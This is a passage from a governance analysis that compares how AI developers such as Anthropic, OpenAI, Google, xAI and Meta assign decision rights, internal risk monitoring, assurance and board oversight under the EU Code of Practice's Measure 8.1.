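A framework that doesn't name a decision-maker also fits poorly with Measure 8.1, which requires signatories to "clearly define" responsibilities. If Meta were a signatory, its unnamed leadership team would probably not meet that requirement. xAI is a signatory, and it would need to show the AI Office considerably more than it has published.

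### "May" and "holistic judgment"

A named decision-maker may still not be answerable to any standard. OpenAI determines whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic asks whether the benefits justify the risks, and xAI allows benefits to outweigh a bad test result. If a company could defend any decision under its own wording, nobody could show that it had broken its commitments.

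This is a fair criticism of xAI and only partly fair to OpenAI, because they use judgement at different points. OpenAI uses it to decide whether a model has reached a certain level of capability. The consequence is then fixed, at least in form, because OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. OpenAI also leans towards caution when assessing capability. It has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and it regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. xAI uses judgement to decide the consequence, so a model can fail the test and still be released.

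OpenAI's rule still relies on judgement, because whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on whether the safeguards are judged sufficient. Anthropic's new standard relies on judgement even more, since weighing benefits against risks requires it at every step. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

A fixed threshold that looks precise can still come to depend on opinion as models approach it. In February 2026, still under its old policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it also wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

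The word "may" also needs careful reading. OpenAI writes that an acceptable model "may be approved", which permits approval without requiring it. This is harmless, because it leaves leadership free to be more careful than the rule requires. But OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit" input from external experts on whether its safeguards are sufficient, which leaves leadership free to skip a check on itself.

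The Code relies heavily on judgement. It never defines an acceptable level of risk and leaves signatories to set their own, but Measure 4.1 requires them to do so in advance and in a form that others can check. For each risk, the company sets measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It explains how it will use the tiers and why they ensure that the risk is acceptable. It adds a safety margin to allow for gains in capability after testing, tests that fail to show everything the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. A holistic judgement is compatible with these requirements if it is about which tier the model has reached and the company records its reasons.

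OpenAI sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, though it calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It sets none for harmful manipulation, meaning the use of models to distort people's behaviour, for example by interfering in elections, because it believes monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code allows other criteria in place of tiers only for risks it does not specify, and it specifies manipulation. For this risk, the complaint that whoever decides answers to no standard is almost literally true, at least on the published text.

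Precise rules make it possible to tell when a company has broken them. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it could report that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late because the rule set a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed and worse testing. The argument is reasonable, but the change also loosened the rule. Nobody can write a rule that precise for how dangerous a model is, but a company can specify who signs off, how long before release the board is told, and what happens if the chief executive and the safety officer disagree. Anthropic still has no rule for such a disagreement.

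## Who inside the company can challenge and check that decision?

A rule for settling disagreements helps only if someone close to the decision is free to disagree. The Code tries to ensure this through support and monitoring (the second line in the three-lines model) and assurance (the third).

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product, but sets no such limit on whoever provides assurance. Under a literal reading, a company could assign assurance to its head of research or to the executive who monitors risk, and either would then report to the directors on their own work. The condition that internal assurance be "appropriate" probably rules this out, but that is a matter of interpretation.

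### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has described the monitoring role most fully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that only Anthropic's documented in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic introduced the post in the first version of its policy in 2023 and, as GovAI notes, kept it in later versions.

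Besides approving decisions and interpreting the policy, the officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with it. The officer also checks whether the policy has enough resources and handles reports of violations. The contract review is useful because a company will find it much harder to hold back a model it has promised to a partner, and the review lets the officer object to the promise.

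The role does not clearly pass the Code's test, though. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", which does not require an executive. The officer is evidently senior, because staff can also report breaches to "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that some executives do. The role may also fail the other half of the test, because nothing in the policy prevents the officer from running research as well.

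A lot therefore depends on who holds the post, and the policy doesn't name anyone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, refers to the chief science officer where the policy refers to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The chief science officer is Jared Kaplan, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. If one person holds both jobs, the officer is clearly an executive, but the independence half of the test is in doubt, because a chief science officer would normally have some responsibility for research, which the Code gives as an example of business that may produce systemic risk. The title doesn't settle the matter, since Anthropic may have put somebody else in charge of training its models. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing who is responsible for each area.

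There is still a reasonable case for choosing a senior scientist. One weakness Arndorfer and Minto found in banks was a second line without the expertise to challenge the first, and a chief science officer would not have that problem. But the Code's test is independence, and a company that wants both expertise and independence could have its best scientist lead the technical review and give the monitoring post to an executive with no part in building models.

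Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company found that the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors, so the policy did not require a full assessment. Anthropic ran automated tests and compared the model with earlier ones, and the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the decision. This followed the rules in force at the time, but an officer who had also contributed to the research would have been judging whether their own work needed a full assessment.

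Before the chief executive and the officer approve a Risk Report, Anthropic also asks the rest of its staff for feedback on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Both approvers receive the comments, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive them after the approval. Staff can't block the approval, but the approvers know that the directors will read the criticism.

In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with staff. It had promised them to all staff who hold its regular clearance, and it now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the others receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic says that some information is both important to the assessment and too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but the change leaves fewer people able to see what was redacted.

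Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in the part on misaligned models. An AI model may well catch mistakes in a long document, but it cannot be an independent check here, because the review concerns how far Anthropic's models can be trusted.

### Advisory groups and safety councils

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, but it reviews the threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) and the reports on capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI keeps a written justification for accepting a model's risks, informed by recommendations from the group and from external experts "as available and appropriate". It is unclear whether that phrase applies to the group or only to the experts. If it applies to the group, OpenAI could complete the justification without the group's recommendation.

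The Code's test applies to a person at executive level, so an advisory group cannot pass it on its own. The Future of Life Institute compares the group with this part of Measure 8.1 but does not identify an executive behind it. OpenAI could probably pass by naming its Head of Preparedness or Chief Compliance Officer, if that person sits at executive level, because both appear to be separate from research and product. OpenAI also describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether its risk management follows the framework. These reviews are a form of monitoring, but a lawyer can confirm that a biological-weapons test took place without knowing whether it was hard enough.

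Google's councils had more formal power, at least under version 2.0 of its framework, because they could presumably delay a response plan by withholding approval. Their independence depends on their members, whom the Future of Life Institute's comparison does not list. If the heads of research and product held a majority on a council, the first line would mostly be reviewing its own decisions.

Councils fit better under oversight and assurance, where the Code accepts bodies as well as individuals. Google could therefore have one council approve plans and another report to the directors on whether the process works, and leave monitoring to an executive.

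Microsoft has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, whose title suggests an executive who is not responsible for selling products. The officer can refuse a release if they are among the executives responsible for AI governance who decide on deployment, but otherwise may have no formal power over releases. G42 has a Frontier AI Governance Board rather than a single executive, and it is unclear whether the board approves releases or only reviews them. Stelling and colleagues gave both companies a low mark for a risk officer because their frameworks mention a related role without describing it in detail.

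The Future of Life Institute could not tell which of Meta's leaders were responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and it found no internal body at xAI with that responsibility. This is more serious for xAI because it has signed the EU Code's safety chapter. xAI's risk owners do not fill this role, because they manage the risks and the monitor is supposed to check on them.

| Role or body | Power over a release | At executive level? | Separate from research and product? |
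|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Approves, jointly with the chief executive | Probably | Doubtful if the chief science officer holds the post |
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Advises | Not a person, and no executive named | Unclear |
| Google: safety councils (version 2.0) | Approve response plans | Not a person, and no executive named | Unclear |
| Microsoft: Chief Responsible AI Officer | Unclear | Probably | Probably, judging by the title |
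| G42: Frontier AI Governance Board | Unclear | Not a person | Unclear |
| Meta | No role identified | No role identified | No role identified |
| xAI | No role identified | No role identified | No role identified |

Most of the doubtful entries may only reflect a lack of detail in the companies' public documents, but in Anthropic's case the public evidence points to a possible conflict.

### Who tells the directors whether the system works?

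Assurance gets even less attention. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve frameworks zero for involving internal audit. Microsoft's is an exception because it refers to independent internal audit, which fits Schuett's expectation that large technology companies would extend their existing auditors' work to AI. The reference shows that Microsoft's auditors could examine its safety framework, but not that they have, or that any of them could tell a good test of cyber capabilities from a poor one.

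G42 instead promises an annual external review. An outside reviewer has less reason to please management than an employee does, but the Code uses external assurance to support a party who is responsible for assurance all year. If nobody inside G42 has that job, nobody makes sure the company acts on the review.

Anthropic commits to regularly reviewing its own implementation of the policy and, about once a year, commissioning a third party to assess whether it kept to the main procedural commitments. Anthropic says the outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Code calls for assurance that the processes are adequate, which is harder to provide.

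Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, publishes a risk report on time, with both required signatures, and sends it to the board the next day. The testers had four days with the model and never tried to get round its refusals. A reviewer checking procedure would find nothing wrong, but one asked about adequacy would first question whether four days was enough.

Another difficulty is that Anthropic's outside review covers the Responsible Scaling Policy but not the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic uses for regulators. The policy also does not specify that the results of either review go to the board. Anthropic may well send them, and adding a sentence to the policy would make that a commitment.

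OpenAI's annual assessment of its framework comes closer to the Code on substance, because it considers whether the framework is adequate. If the assessment finds that OpenAI has not followed its commitments under the Code, the company draws up and carries out a plan to correct this. But OpenAI conducts the assessment itself. Its legal function chooses which developments to take into account and oversees updates to the framework, so the people who maintain the framework have a large part in judging it. The directors receive material updates "for oversight", but OpenAI doesn't commit to sending them the assessment.

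An outsider therefore checks procedure at Anthropic, and insiders check adequacy at OpenAI, but neither company has publicly committed to having an independent party tell its directors whether risk management is adequate. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of audit in the frameworks of Meta and xAI. xAI intends to make some information available for third-party review, including whether it has followed its framework, but outsiders who read it have no duty to report to xAI's directors.

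### Security audits

Several frameworks use the word "audit" for something much narrower. OpenAI checks its security controls through penetration testing (simulated break-ins), SOC 2 Type II audits, and certification under ISO 27001, the international standard for information security. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Google's framework mentioned auditing only as one example of a possible safeguard.

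Security audits matter for systemic risk because a thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, which is why the Code has a separate commitment on security. But a company could pass a security audit and still have badly underestimated what its model can do, so it can't rely on these audits to check the rest of its risk management.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework required an audit of the security programme for models under the stronger of the two levels of safeguards then in use. Its recommended methods included independent validation of "threat modeling and risk assessment results". This recommendation appears under security, so it does not call for an audit of the whole system, though its wording could suggest one. Anthropic was to share the findings with management, whereas assurance under the Code goes to the directors.

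ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, offers a wider check. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub, last updated in July 2026, that it has achieved the standard. OpenAI's framework describes its approach as "informed by" the same standard, but the certificates it lists concern security. Certification would help a company show that it has a working management system for AI, but it would be weaker evidence that the company's tests for biological weapons risks are good, because the standard covers AI governance in general.

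### Outside review of the risks

Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports comes closest to an outside judgement on substance. Reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They assess the strength of its reasoning, identify claims they disagree with, recommend ways to reduce the risks and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings, and they are free to criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review as long as they do not disclose confidential information.

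The reviewing organisation, the individuals involved and anyone above them must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals and those above them must also have no family, romantic or household ties to anyone who works there. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had to approve the choice of reviewer, and it can also request a review.

The Code defines an "independent external" party as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. It applies the term to model evaluators but not to auditors. Anthropic excludes teams whose revenue and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A reviewer who earned half of its income from AI developers might pass this test and fail the Code's definition, though Anthropic's other rules would still apply.

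The main limit is that Anthropic rarely has to hold an external review. The policy requires one only if the Trust requests it, or if a report both covers models that are "highly capable" in the policy's demanding sense and omits information a reader would need to judge its conclusions. For other reports, Anthropic will "work toward" external review. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes Risk Reports as "subject to review by independent external parties" without mentioning these conditions, so readers could expect more than the policy promises.

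Reviews may also come too late to change a decision. Anthropic sends a report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer have ordinarily approved the report before reviewers receive it. Anthropic hopes the review will finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may later require this. Since July 2026 it has also allowed different reviewers to read different sections. This makes it easier to find the right expertise, but it could mean that nobody outside the company checks whether the sections fit together.

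Anthropic calls the whole arrangement an experiment because, it says, there are no well-established organisations or procedures for this kind of review. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports but affirmed that the risk was low. Readers need both findings, and a procedural review would not have provided either.

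### Embedded evaluators and the Illinois law

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to do so without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. He now wants legislation to cover embedded evaluators, testing and auditing.

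Embedded evaluators could address a long-standing complaint that the second line sees only what the first line shows it. With an employee's access, they can read the test logs and ask the engineers why they dropped an experiment. But they may gradually come to think like the company's own staff. They also depend on the company for their access, which the Code's definition might treat as operational dependence, so the terms of the arrangement matter.

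As Amodei summarises it, the pledge covers access but not a vote on releases. Evaluators would count towards assurance under Measure 8.1 if they reported to the directors on whether risk management was adequate. If they reported only to the safety team, they would be supporting the second line. Either role could be valuable, but a company should not present the same evaluators as filling both.

Amodei also writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, advocated similar steps. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers an external auditor. Press reports name Meta and NVIDIA, which have not signed the Code, among the signatories. The accord is voluntary, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

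Illinois will go further by requiring audits from 2028, more than two years after the EU's duties took effect. An audit there would count as external assurance under the Code if it examined how the company manages all its systemic risks and its findings reached the directors. If it checked only whether the company had followed its own published framework, it would resemble Anthropic's procedural review, and a company with a vaguer framework would pass more easily.

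### Is a second line of control only a formality?

People who work in a fast-moving laboratory may doubt that these checks change decisions. Few people can tell whether a test has brought out everything a model can do, and many of those who can helped build the model or are likely to work with the people who did. Monitors without that expertise approve whatever they are given. Companies also release models so often that a thorough review of one may finish after training on the next has begun. Skeptics may therefore see a second line as adding only signatures and delay, while the real checking happens among the researchers.

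Stelling and colleagues respond that in other high-risk industries, independent checks help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. They add that the lack of such checks may matter more as models become more capable and competition increases. If so, speed strengthens the case for a separate monitor. The researchers may be the best judges of the test, but they also have a launch date to meet, so someone without one should decide whether their evidence is good enough.

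This argument is persuasive about independence but less so about competence. It also rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Stelling and colleagues make it in one sentence, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three-lines model reduces risk. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with other industries. Traditional high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, but some AI harms could be too large or too permanent for that. They conclude that AI developers may need to act earlier than those industries did, but a sceptic could conclude that auditors do not yet know what to look for.

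The sceptic's point applies mainly to technical audits. A company does not need better science to give its monitor a reporting line outside research, or to have someone report to the directors. Stelling and colleagues found that the gap between typical and best practice was widest in risk governance. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow established governance practices from elsewhere, while analysing AI risks may need methods still in development.

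Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce, but Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy provides some. Besides the late evaluations, Anthropic found that it had changed its autonomy tests without updating the policy, although an ambiguity in the text could be read as requiring an update. Its tests in one area had not been designed to show the required safety margin for a sixfold increase in scaling. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

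The missing techniques were the review's most worrying finding, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. But Anthropic also judged the seriousness of the findings itself, and concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It decided to track compliance better and make its policies more flexible. An independent party reporting to the directors might have reached the same conclusion, but the directors would have had much better reason to believe it.

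One of the resulting changes made later checks harder. The old policy had specific testing rules, such as devoting 1% of computing power to drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic replaced several of them with general requirements because specific methods go out of date. A reviewer can easily check whether a company used the 1%, but has to judge the testing itself to tell whether the company tried hard enough, and Anthropic's annual outside review does not do that.

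## What can the board do?

In most companies, only the directors can overrule or replace the chief executive. The Code gives them responsibility for oversight. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, a company is presumed to satisfy the Measure if it assigns this responsibility to a specific committee at supervisory board level or to "suitable independent bodies (such as councils or boards)". On a literal reading, the presumption doesn't cover a company whose board deals with AI risk only as a whole, though that company may still satisfy the Measure.

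### Informing, consulting and asking for approval

Executives can inform the board about a release, consult it but remain free to ignore its view, or be required to get its approval. The board may separately have the power to reverse a decision, so even a board that is only informed may be able to stop a release, but it has to act to do so. Under an approval rule, the model isn't released until the board agrees. Directors work part-time, and if they are busy or inattentive, the model will be released unless their approval is required.

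A company can be presumed to comply with Measure 8.1 even if it only informs the directors of its release decisions, because the measure requires the committee to oversee "processes and measures" and does not give it a vote on individual models. But the arrangement must also be appropriate for the risks of the company's models. If a model is close to the company's highest risk tier, the arrangement is probably not appropriate if the committee learns of the release afterwards and cannot reverse it.

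The audit committee at Larkfield, the invented company, has AI risk in its charter. If the committee meets once a quarter and the head of product launches a model the week after a meeting, the committee hears about the launch almost three months later. By then, customers have built the model into their own products and a recall would be expensive, so the directors can do very little despite their formal oversight role.

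### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the widest formal powers of any board body at these companies. When the Code came out in July 2025, the Preparedness Framework already provided for the committee to receive information on the company's process and decisions. The committee could also "reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI was then a business controlled by a non-profit and was planning a restructuring.

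OpenAI's first proposal, which it had dropped by July 2025, would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After reviews by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI completed a different plan in October 2025. This plan made the business a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee stayed with the Foundation.

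The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's thresholds would permit the release. The company and the Foundation also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, which is unusual because most boards can rewrite a committee's charter without telling outsiders. A San Francisco court resolves disputes about the memorandum.

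It is unclear whether OpenAI now needs the committee's approval for each release. An "effective approval right" could mean that the committee must approve every model, or only that it can veto what it chooses to examine. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders do not know what the right covers. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the committee. This sounds more like a power to veto than a requirement that the committee approve each release.

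There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its questions before the final review had led to delays many other times. He reported no pushback from the company. His testimony shows that the committee sees at least some models before release and that management has complied with its requests. However, the public does not know which models were delayed or why. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, since a committee might meet none if it asked only for what management would readily give.

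Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings (Fortune, 2025). For most of the first year, every other Foundation director, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control. OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) until 2021 and has since evaluated models for the US government. He joined the committee and observes the company's board without a vote.

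Christiano's appointment improves the committee because he has the technical knowledge to question a safety case and owes no duty to the company's stockholders. He also kept his government post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The promise of a second separate director appears to have been met, but the rest of the overlap remains.

OpenAI presents a weaker oversight arrangement under the Code than the one it has. For the EU, it assigns oversight to the full board of its Irish subsidiary rather than to a committee, and those directors probably have little say over releases. The Safety and Security Committee would fit the Code's "suitable independent bodies" much better, and it already receives material updates to the same framework. OpenAI had not updated its older Preparedness Framework since April 2025 when Not For Private Gain reviewed it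 in September 2026, so the document did not reflect that the committee now belongs to the Foundation.

### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer guarantees that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust will hear about a decision before the company acts on it, but it gives them a new right to approve decisions in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

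The Trust's main power is choosing directors. Its trustees are independent and have no financial interest in Anthropic's success. The Trust holds one share of a special class, Class T, which pays nothing and which the trustees cannot sell. That share lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has not published the agreement that governs them.

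In practice, the Trust's directors did not make up a majority of the board in October 2026. The LessWrong user loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that month and counted seven board seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was vacant.

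The chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. While one of the Trust's seats is empty, the three directors it elected could therefore lose a vote to the other three, with Amodei casting the deciding vote on a Risk Report he had already approved. The Trust could solve this problem by filling the seat.

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public and filed the registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Under the proposed structure, one special share would give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each founder still at the company would have one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

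According to most accounts of the filing, the Trust still elects a majority of the board. But *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics, describes a condition on the seventh seat. The Trust directly elects three directors and nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to that person's appointment or removal. If this is right, the Trust can count on three votes, and its majority depends on someone the founders have accepted.

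Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust has power over its board. *Who controls powerful AI?* (The Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. That committee can limit the Trust's control of the board.

The Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to elect directors willing to do so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. In the earlier certificate, loops had found nothing that let other shareholders do this without the Trust's consent, although the unpublished trust agreement might. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like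 a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. This is a fair description of a group whose expertise ranges from national security to social enterprise, but a body that appoints directors can leave judging a biological-weapons test to them, provided it chooses people who can do so or who know whom to ask.

For the Code, the most useful fact in the filing is probably that Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, the kind of specific committee that the presumption describes. The Trust elected both of its members, Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI specialist, though Narasimhan's company has to prove to regulators that its products are safe. How much the committee can do depends on whether it sees a Risk Report early enough to object.

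### Councils of managers and boards with no stated role

Google's safety councils had to approve response plans under version 2.0 of its framework, which is a stronger role than being informed, but their members are probably managers. The Code mentions councils by name, but it requires them to be independent and places them alongside the directors, above the executives. It also lets assurance providers report to either the council or the directors. A council whose members depend on the chief executive for their jobs and promotions does not belong at that level, because the executives would be overseeing themselves. A council with a majority of outsiders on fixed terms might qualify.

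The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, can overrule any of these councils. The passages that the Future of Life Institute quotes do not give any board committee a role in AI risk. A general power to intervene isn't enough for the presumption, because every board has one. Alphabet could easily fix this by adding AI risk to an existing committee's charter and having the councils report to that committee.

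Executives also make the final release decisions at Microsoft and Amazon. Both are large listed companies with experienced board committees, so either may have given a committee oversight of these decisions without mentioning it in the release procedure.

The Future of Life Institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework. At Meta, the only body it found was the leadership team that makes the decision. The finding matters more for xAI because Meta has not signed the Code.

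| Developer | Body and timing | Degree of involvement | Can it reverse a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board, before release in at least some cases | Informed, and possibly must approve | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Board and Trust, before the company went ahead | Informed | Only through the board's general powers |
| Anthropic, late 2026 | Board and Trust, promptly after approval | Informed, but must approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role | Only through the board's general powers, except where it must approve |
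| Google (version 2.0) | Safety councils, once a model reaches an alert threshold | Councils must approve, and the board has no stated role | Councils can withhold approval |
| Microsoft and Amazon | No board committee in the release procedure | Not stated | Only through the board's general powers |
| Meta and xAI | No body identified | Not stated | Only through the board's general powers |

OpenAI and, since its filing, Anthropic have a body that matches the Code's description. It is less clear whether Anthropic had one in July 2025, because its policy then involved the whole board. Anthropic could have argued that the Trust was a suitable independent body, since the Trust received the same reports as the board and its trustees had no financial stake.

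### The White House accord

Six companies have made a separate promise about their boards. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses it too. Fourth, an independent board committee oversees the other three layers, receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

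The accord goes further than the Code on oversight by requiring a committee of the board, not a council of managers, and by making that committee responsible for getting problems fixed. It would also fill the gap in assurance at Anthropic and OpenAI, but it does not give the committee a vote on releases. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company's committee may receive a very different kind of report. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

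OpenAI could say that it had already kept the promise about boards, since its Safety and Security Committee predates the accord by two years. But that committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The company's own board has an Audit & Risk Committee of independent directors under the California memorandum, and OpenAI could assign the task to that committee or split it between the two. Anthropic disclosed its safety and risk committee four weeks after signing, though the accord may not have prompted this.

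For Google, Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, the promise means setting up such a committee or giving the job to an existing one. A company can do the latter by amending a charter, which attracts little attention. For xAI, keeping the promise would also fix the gap in its oversight under the Code. Meta declined to sign the European Code but has now accepted a similar oversight arrangement in a voluntary American accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but are not among the accord's signatories.

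### Can directors be independent of the people who chose them?

A committee with full formal powers may still do little if its members owe their seats to the person they oversee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so a director who blocks his model may lose their seat at the next annual meeting. Investors who choose directors pose a different problem, since they may not be close to the chief executive but do want a return. The accord's word "independent" does not solve this, because the usual tests require only that a director is not an employee and has no compromising business ties. A controlling founder can choose and replace directors who pass those tests.

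Directors' business ties can be a problem even where a non-profit is in charge. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors appointed to both of OpenAI's boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. Under the memorandum, the company's own board decides which relationships compromise a director's independence.

Special trusts and non-profit control address the problem by letting people who were not appointed by the founder or the investors choose the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic do this in different ways, with complementary strengths and weaknesses.

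The first difference is financial. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from their share, whatever happens to the company's value. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, and Not For Private Gain values the stake at close to $200 billion. Because the Foundation intends to spend this wealth on charity, its directors have a respectable reason to want the company to grow, which makes their conflict of interest harder to notice.

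OpenAI's rules deal with that conflict by requiring the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders, who include the Foundation. Not For Private Gain called this restriction a critical foundational requirement, and it covers everything the committee does. Anthropic's directors have the more ordinary duty of balancing stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose. They may therefore vote for a release partly because a delay would be expensive, which OpenAI's directors may not do when the decision concerns safety or security.

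The restriction is less strict than it sounds, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who believes a faster release will cure diseases sooner can vote for it while considering only the mission. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. This does not change directors' legal duty, because the memorandum ties them to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. But the filing gives no sign that OpenAI reads the mission cautiously.

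California's attorney general can also take disputes over OpenAI's arrangement to court, and must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change that weakens its right to appoint directors. Anthropic's Trust has no equivalent outside enforcer. Its trustees answer to one another under an agreement that the public cannot read, so outsiders would find it hard to know whether the trustees were using their powers badly or not at all.

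One argument for the founders' control at Anthropic is that founders whom investors cannot remove are free to accept a costly delay. Anthropic warns investors that it may give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The founders' control protects safety only as long as they want to be careful. A board matters most if they stop, and the Trust's uncertain hold on the seventh seat would then matter a great deal.

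Even undisputed legal power may fail in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do, but reinstated him within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Removing a chief executive can put the whole company at risk, so smaller powers may be more useful. A committee that can ask for a delay, as OpenAI's has done, can act on a disagreement without taking that risk.

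Companies with a controlling founder could adopt a version of this without a trust or a non-profit. They could give safety committee members fixed terms that the founder cannot cut short. They could also require the committee's consent before releasing a model in the highest risk tier, and leave founders such as Zuckerberg and Musk in control of everything else.

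## Are staff, money and computing power set aside for risk management?

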